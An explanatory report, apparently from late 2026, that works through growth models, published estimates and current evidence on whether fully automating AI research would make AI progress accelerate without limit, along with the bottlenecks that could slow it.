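The exponent in the numerator, λ (lambda), measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent in the denominator, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the pace of a fixed group of researchers halves every time software quality doubles, because the easy gains have already been made. For example, a developer can remove the duplicate pages from its training text only once.

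With a fixed number of people, then, the pace falls. It has kept up so far with the help of a growing number of researchers. Full automation changes where the growth in effort comes from. If AI does all the research, better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, and *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *E = kA* into the equation and collecting the constants into *c* gives

*dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)*

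and the pace becomes *c × A^(λ−β)*.

When *A* doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the pace rises, so the next doubling comes sooner and raises the pace again. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last. If the two are equal, the pace stays constant. The returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are therefore above 1 when progress accelerates and below 1 when it slows.

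A closely related paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, and they are nearly equal when β is close to 1, so the difference is easy to miss. But with λ at 1.40 and β at 0.70, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.70. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

The step from *A* to *E* holds exactly if *A* measures how efficiently developers can run a model, because halving the cost of a copy doubles the number of copies. The step is more doubtful if research makes the systems smarter instead, because someone then has to decide how many extra researchers a smarter system is worth. Chan and colleagues simply assume that the number rises in proportion. Ord calls growth from efficiency alone an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as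 something of a lower bound, since developers could also spend the research effort on making AI smarter. But extra copies help little if the model isn't capable enough. Even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing to AI research today.

### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. They take software quality to be doubling every 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast better software reduces the computing power needed for training. That is a growth rate of 0.154 a month. Suppose AI takes over all the research today and the stock of chips stays fixed. Solving the equation gives the pace after *t* months as a multiple of today's:

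*pace = 1 / (1 − 0.154 × (λ − β) × t)*

The other case keeps λ at 1.40 but sets *r* at 0.9, which makes β about 1.56.

| Months from full automation | Pace if r = 1.39 | Software quality if r = 1.39 | Pace if r = 0.9 | Software quality if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 0.81 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 10 | 380 | 0.74 | 7.2 |

If *r* is 1.39, progress is ten times faster after 15 months, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If *r* is 0.9, progress is about a quarter slower after 15 months, and a doubling takes six months instead of four and a half. Even so, software is by then seven times better than at the start, so a feedback loop that fades can still change a great deal first. The two cases look similar for the first five months.

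Chan and colleagues themselves estimate that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. They count whole doublings, with the first taking 4.5 months and each later one taking 76% as long as the one before. In the continuous equation, progress starts accelerating immediately, so the first doubling takes just under four months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that software quality becomes infinite after 16.65 months if 4.5 months describes the current growth rate, and after 19 months if it is the actual length of the first doubling.

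Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before this date. Progress is limited because some problems have to be solved in order and chips can run only so fast. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted the same type of curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. It stopped matching the data within about ten years, when population growth stopped accelerating.

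The value of *r* must eventually fall below 1, because there is a physical limit to what a given stock of chips can do, but nobody knows how much software can improve before then. If the room for improvement ran out after a tenfold gain in software quality, the pace of progress would peak at about two and a half times today's. If it ran out after a 400-fold gain, the pace would exceed ten times today's.

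The timing is also less certain than *r*. The ratio *r* = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how soon. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because the usual theory assumes that extra researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, progress reaches the tenfold pace after 21 months instead of 15.

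### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* without waiting for full automation. When the pace is steady, E^λ/A^β is constant, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of software quality. That makes *r* the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubled twice over some period while software quality doubled three times, *r* was 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, returns are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty.

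Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), applied this to three fields of AI: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field, and measured research effort by counting published papers in a public catalogue. Their central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9, and highest for language models. The 90% intervals were wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The exponents of 1.40 and 1.01 in the worked case are averages over these three fields, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the separate exponents can't be estimated precisely from the data.

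Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. Language models use residual connections, for example, which owe much to computer vision researchers whom a count of language papers leaves out. Counting more of academia would probably lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of *r*. But computing power also grew quickly in the same years, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain credited to better algorithms appears only at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would therefore be lower than the historical record suggests. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

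They also measured effort inside OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on compute about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency for language models in general about threefold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. That puts *r* at about 0.96, while another reasonable way of measuring effort in the same field gives 1.9.

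Computer chess has much better data, because the ratings of chess programs give a year-by-year record. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, and the one for chess is 0.83. This is the lowest of the estimates and comes from the cleanest data, which counts against an explosion, but it isn't decisive because chess programs are very different from language models.

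Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments. For instance, a developer could give its researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measure how much software progress each one makes. They also doubt the equation itself. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Economists designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce many times over within a few years.

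The evidence so far fits both columns of the table. It shows that an acceleration is plausible, but not whether the true value is above or below 1.

### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI are both necessary

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation lets quantity make up for quality without limit. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits software progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Doing those tasks better counts as a gain in efficiency.

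If AI becomes more efficient without becoming more capable, the tasks that only people can do will limit research output. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and becomes so efficient that it does them instantly. People still have to do the other half, and research needs both. At Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, total research output rises about sixfold and then stops rising. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 370-fold.

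Improving capability without efficiency also fails to produce an explosion, because AI learns to do more kinds of work but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of it. An explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to be above 1, and the lower of the two determines the acceleration in the long run. AI does not have to do every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

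Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by using staff numbers at frontier developers as the measure of research effort. Staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold, which gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency for every doubling of effort, just above the threshold.

Capability is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Tadepalli uses the time people needed for 96 of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and a little under half of this growth came from software rather than extra compute. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

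That figure depends heavily on METR's tasks being typical of research. Somebody could write down and grade those tasks, while real research probably contains more long, vague ones. But even if each doubling of the horizon automated only about 30% of the remaining work, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the capability returns would still be about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range based on published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover a small and noisy literature.

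The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter most. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Uncertainty about how fast time horizons grow hardly affects the outcome, although time horizons get far more attention than efficiency. Chan and colleagues estimate that time horizons have recently been doubling about every three months, but the growth rate was probably high enough already.

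Estimates of efficiency progress differ enormously. When Tadepalli counts only the improvements that work equally well at every scale, using experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency grows about 9% a year and the returns are 0.1, which means there is almost no feedback loop. The falling price of running openly available models, adjusted for better chips, gives efficiency growth of about 3.2-fold a year and returns of 1.4. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. After a similar adjustment, that would give returns of about 2.5 and a very strong feedback loop, though not all of the fall came from better algorithms.

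A return of 1.07 would also make for a slow explosion. With that return, λ at 1.40 and efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, Chan and colleagues' equation gives more than ten years for progress to reach ten times today's pace. Tadepalli calculates that lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent the explosion. That makes efficiency a good target in principle for anyone who wants to slow AI down, but nobody can measure efficiency progress anywhere near that precisely.

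Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also leaves out the added benefit of an AI system having better research judgement than any person, which makes an explosion look harder.

### Adding chips and money to the loop

A software feedback loop that fades by itself might still accelerate as part of a larger loop. AI systems that do research can also design chips, and better chips can run more of these systems. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors, where research in one sector makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research.

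A simplified case shows how the loops combine. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips. The effective workforce is then proportional to software quality multiplied by chip quality, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Progress accelerates if the *r* for software and the *r* for chips add up to more than 1. With an *r* of 0.9, growth from software alone would slow over time, but adding chips with an *r* of just 0.2 would bring the total to 1.1. The past record suggests that the *r* for chips is much higher than 0.2, since Davidson and colleagues find that diminishing returns have been far weaker in hardware than in other sectors.

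In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks everywhere else leads to infinite growth within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that 13% would be enough if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods.

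Thirteen percent is startlingly low, and it depends heavily on the assumption, in this version of the model, that enough AI output can always make up for slow progress on the tasks left to people. With half of all tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, output would be unlimited, whereas in Tadepalli's model it would increase only about sixfold. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks from the remaining human tasks important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The two papers are therefore closer than their headline numbers suggest, because the speed of automation is decisive in both. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy only slightly above the threshold may take many decades to explode.

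Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, in which AI helps to make more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The loops it rates as most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest to take effect, so a burst of software progress could come first and fade, and a slower acceleration could follow years later, once AI-designed chips and the factories to make them were ready.

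## What could slow the feedback loop

The simplest form of the growth equation assumes that AI research is pure thinking, that any number of researchers can work at once, and that a better model joins the workforce as soon as someone invents it. Real research also needs computing power for experiments, includes tasks that AI can't yet do, and takes months whenever it involves training a new model. Any of these could slow the loop even if *r* is above 1.

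### Compute for experiments

AI researchers often don't know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. If a developer had a million automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments, especially since they would be running on the same chips.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as careful planning might save a dozen trial runs. They are *complements* if neither is much use alone, like left and right shoes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 for shoes, below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The table applies their standard formula to research effort, weighting researchers and compute equally and holding compute fixed while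 the number of researchers grows.

| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers can only double research effort. Progress then slows as ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. With σ above 1, the usual condition that *r* exceed 1 applies. With σ at exactly 1, the threshold for *r* is higher. It is 3 if researchers account for a third of research effort and compute for two thirds.

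To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, from 2014 to 2024. σ is 2 if compute per employee rises by 2% whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

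They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models of the day. Counting these experiments rather than raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for shoes.

The two estimates disagree because two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. But the largest models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, as they would if researchers couldn't replace it.

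Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The ratio is therefore uncertain even for 2024, and it could easily have changed over the eleven years the estimates cover.

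The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89) when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

A value of σ just below 1 would do little to slow the feedback loop. With equal weights and σ at 0.89, research effort could rise more than 250-fold before reaching its ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a similar point from Epoch AI, which said that the length of any acceleration depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other, and that it knew of no good estimate of this.

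The main reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Researchers already forecast the performance of large models by training much smaller ones and extending the trend. If experiments on models a thousandth of full size are informative enough, researchers can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment.

Whitfill and Wu show that running experiments at a thousandth of full size doesn't remove the bottleneck by itself. It multiplies the number of experiments by a thousand once, while the number of automated researchers keeps growing. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because developers also use them to train better full-size models, and the experiments have to grow with them. The bottleneck disappears only if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, so that a thousandth of full size is enough this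 year and a ten-thousandth next year.

Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation from small experiments. They add that developers could also switch to approaches that need less compute, or find improvements without running experiments. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with size, so a single small test would have understated it, but a series of tests at increasing sizes would have revealed the trend. Small experiments are least helpful for methods that only work in large models.

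### Tasks left to people

If a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly, people still need ten days for the rest. The project goes ten times faster, and making the AI better at its 90% doesn't speed it up further. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the work still left to people.

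The last steps of automation therefore matter as much as all the earlier ones. Automating the first 90% of research makes it up to ten times faster, and automating 90% of the remainder makes it up to ten times faster again. If people keep doing 10% of the work, research speeds up once and then slows as ideas get harder to find. The maximum speedup keeps rising as long as people's share keeps shrinking.

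In Tadepalli's model, the share shrinks whenever AI improves but never reaches zero. At Tadepalli's estimated pace of automation, the ceiling under Amdahl's law would rise about 13-fold a year, or 2.7-fold at the bottom of the range.

Amdahl's law is also stricter than Tadepalli's model. Automating 90% of tasks allows a tenfold speed-up under Amdahl's law but about a 370-fold speed-up in Tadepalli's model, because Tadepalli lets abundant work on automated tasks partly make up for scarce work on the others. For example, a team might run many more analyses and need fewer expert judgements. The greater danger to the loop is that the share of tasks not yet automated stops shrinking. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

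The same arithmetic applies to the AI system that the research improves. Suppose a model needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total would only halve, and it could fall no further until AI could help with the other. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, that share can at most double.

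*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts "growth spurts" because AI may help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as faster code, and less with those that are harder to check, such as new model designs. Progress would surge while the easily checked parts improved, then stall when the others became the bottleneck. An observer during a spurt could mistake it for the start of explosive growth.

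### How many researchers can work at once

In the standard growth equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) criticises this equation using the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers joining the factory today could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

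Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents work on the same project. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them all at once.

Experiments and coordination could both slow the feedback loop. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but don't shorten each run. Coordination matters because a million researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. Automated researchers have an advantage over humans here because they can share code and records without years of schooling, but copies of the same model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance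 quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

If coordination tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, Trammell finds that the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

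Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He says hardly anyone has studied how fast coordination tools improve. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

There may be a limit that better coordination can't remove. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that some problems need steps that depend on one another and can't efficiently run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts new scientific insight in this category, so adding more agents would not produce it any sooner. Faster agents could still speed up the work, however. A system that thought a hundred times faster than a person could get through a year of it in under four days.

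### The time one round takes

In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software quality reaches infinity after about 17 months. On a chart, the curve gets steeper as it approaches a vertical line at that date, called a *vertical asymptote*. Ord shows that this result depends on every improvement feeding back into research instantly. In reality, each trip around the loop takes some time, which he calls the *generation time*.

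Suppose each round takes three months and squares the AI's capability, from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. Capability grows very fast but stays finite, because only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period. To reach infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds would have to fit in before it, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero.

The time each round of improvement takes also has to shrink quickly enough for growth to reach a vertical asymptote, a date by which improvement becomes infinite. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter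 of the first, their sum would grow without limit and there would be no such date. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires only that the total time for all rounds is finite and that the improvements add up without limit, so the improvement in each round can even get smaller.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential and never reach infinity. Ord's example is

*dA/dt = A log A*

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the pace is log *A*. The pace of an exponential is constant, but this one keeps rising with *A*, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. To solve the equation, let *u* = log *A*. Then *du/dt* = *u*, so *u* grows exponentially, and

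*A(t) = A₀^(e^t)*

where *A₀* is the starting value. This is finite at every time *t*. Starting from 10, *A* reaches 100 after 0.69 units of time, 10,000 after 1.39 and 100 million after 2.08. By contrast, *dA/dt = A²* would go from 10 to infinity in 0.1 units.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but developing a better training method takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so their gains soon run out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that physical work such as making chips can't speed up without limit. If developers can't shorten the rounds any further and each round brings the same percentage gain, growth becomes an ordinary exponential,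 though possibly a very fast one.

Li and colleagues prove a related result for the growth equation itself. They assume that an improvement takes a fixed time *D* to reach the AI workforce, so the size of the workforce depends on software quality *D* months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on software quality today. Any delay, however short, keeps software quality finite at all times, whatever the value of *r*. If the delay is three months, for example, the workforce over the next three months depends entirely on software that already exists, so it is finite and can make only finite progress. The same is true of every later three-month period.

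Progress can still become very fast. With a three-month delay and *r* at 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold improvement would become roughly millionfold half a year later.

But the delay matters long before that. The figures below come from solving Li and colleagues' equation numerically, starting from today's pace of software progress.

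| | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time until software is 400 times better | 15 months | 22 months |
| Pace at that point, compared with today | 10 times | 3 times |
| Time until the pace is ten times today's | 15 months | About 3 years |

At today's pace, a 400-fold improvement would take 39 months. The delayed loop would still save well over a year, but it would look much less like an explosion. If software could improve no more than 400-fold, the pace would peak at about three times today's.

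Three months is roughly the length of a large training run, but not every improvement has to wait for one. A developer can start using a more efficient way of running an existing model almost at once, and the theorem does not cover a loop that combines delayed and instant improvements. Chan and colleagues mention two other ways to save time: improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, and making training efficient enough to reach a given level sooner. They don't know how far either could go.

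### Whether AI can direct its own improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, sets out the case of sceptics who doubt that AI can steer research at all without people. Models that train on their own output without an outside signal get worse. Even with such a signal, limits on compute and physics may prevent runaway growth. Current systems also lack research taste, the ability to pick problems worth solving, which an intelligence explosion would probably need most. The AI researcher François Chollet argues more broadly that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns will prevent the rapid emergence of systems beyond human control, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

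*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects these doubts to developers' reliance on training tasks whose answers a computer can check. Getting better at such tasks doesn't make a model good at deciding which question to ask. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of AI research to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the sound soon degenerates into noise. Many agents running the same model lack the variety to escape this. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is.

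His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did not respond to feedback or change course when an approach was clearly failing. The test was demanding because the agents couldn't look up the answers and the graders knew the problems well. It shows a serious weakness in the agents of mid-2026, but it doesn't show whether that weakness will last.

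The microphone comparison is less convincing, because AI research is not a closed loop. An agent can test a change to a training method by training a model and measuring whether the model is better, and this result comes from outside the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also answers the question about the "self" by arguing that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite its own code. Agents, people, automated tests and computers can form the loop together, as long as the improvements from one round help to produce the next. But the paper adds that AI doing more of the work doesn't by itself show that such a process is under way.

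Research taste may be improving as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions in AI research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. The comparison tested choices about the next step in an existing project, which are easier than choosing the project, so it only partly answers Salvaggio. The survey also notes that none of the sceptics' results limits what AI can achieve when people set the direction.

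The most persuasive sceptical argument is that the loop may accelerate but its effects will be narrow. Finding better algorithms takes only some of the abilities that matter in the wider economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that these narrow abilities could speed up their own growth while broader abilities lagged behind. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current methods work on tasks where nobody has a clear way to grade the results. On this view, AI might transform mathematics and software within a year but remain mediocre at running a company. The main counterargument is that a narrow system might discover how to make models learn from very few examples, which would help them with almost everything else.

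### Stopping acceleration, or only limiting it

Most of these brakes could either end the acceleration or merely cap or delay it, depending on facts that nobody has yet measured.

| Brake | Stops acceleration if | Only caps or delays it if |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Thinking can't replace full-size experiments | AI keeps getting better at learning from small ones |
| Tasks left to people | Their share stops shrinking | Their share keeps shrinking fast enough |
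| Limits on working in parallel | Coordination tools support only exponential growth | The tools improve faster than the technology as a whole |
| Time per round | Rounds stop getting shorter and each brings the same percentage gain | The gain per round keeps growing |
| Lack of checkable results | AI can't learn to choose useful research questions | AI learns to choose them, but slowly |

Even the conditions in the middle column might take effect only after a large speed-up. If AI made every step of research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, the pace would return to a steady state, but each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress. Ord warns that this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

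## Whether AI progress is already speeding up

The growth equation describes research that AI does entirely by itself. No developer has reached that point, but AI already does enough of the work that strong feedback should be detectable. It could show up in how much work AI does, how difficult its completed tasks are, or how quickly new models improve on old ones. Developers publish plenty about how much work AI does but very little about the pace of improvement, which is the quantity in the equation.

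### How much of the research AI does

AI systems wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development completed by AI systems with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, double the figure five weeks earlier.

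The speed-up can't be worked out from the 26% alone. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, Amdahl's law would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with the other 74%, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because some of what AI does is work people would not otherwise have done. If people still run 100 experiments and AI adds 35 more, AI's share is again 26%, but nobody has saved any time. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. The skipped experiments were presumably the less promising ones.

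Extrapolating from the 26% is no more reliable. A straight line through the two figures reaches 90% in September 2027, while an S-shaped curve, the usual shape when a new technology replaces an old one, gets there in January 2027. If the remaining tasks are much harder than the ones AI has taken over so far, neither projection is useful.

Extra work also complicates measures of code output. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which adds that the company's figures are unaudited and were published days after Anthropic filed to go public. If AI writes between 80% and 90% of that code, each engineer still writes between 0.8 and 1.6 times as much as before, so most of the AI's code adds to what people write rather than replacing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly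 an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### Whether more code means more output

The size of the overstatement depends on how much finished work the extra code yields. Engineers can merge more code without achieving more, for instance by building tools that nobody uses.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of code adds 20% to finished work. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is three doublings, so finished work would rise about 1.7-fold. If each doubling added 50%, it would rise about 3.4-fold. A very large rise in code could therefore produce only a modest rise in finished work, and we can't tell from the amount of code which figure is closer to the truth.

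A controlled experiment could measure the benefit directly, but METR has found such experiments increasingly hard to run. Its first, with data from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer when they used AI. METR began a larger experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the experiment likely understates the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

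Asking people how much faster they work is easier but less reliable. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, staff estimated the speed-up from the company's best internal model at about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had found such answers poorly calibrated. The risk report had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

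### Longer tasks and research judgement

Tests of what models can do avoid some of these problems, because the tester chooses the tasks and checks the results. METR's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Tadepalli put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. The horizon is now growing about 1.2 times as fast, though the change of tasks could account for some of the difference.

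METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models it tests. Most of the old tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). Adding a 27-hour task requires writing it and then having skilled people each spend more than three working days on it to measure how long it takes. At the present rate of progress, a set whose longest tasks take 100 hours would last about seven months before models could complete half of those longest tasks.

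A time horizon is also a poor guide to how well models do work that can't be graded automatically. METR's update included some tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing AI evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the first result shows a weakness in work that the feedback loop requires.

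AI does better at judging research ideas that somebody has already proposed. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are more accurate than human experts at predicting which ideas will work. AI systems working on their own have also beaten experts at solving a problem in AI safety research. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

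Good predictions matter because computing power for experiments is scarce. A developer that can skip the worse half of its experiments effectively doubles its computing power. But someone still has to come up with the ideas. METR's evaluation-design task also required models to do this, and they failed at it.

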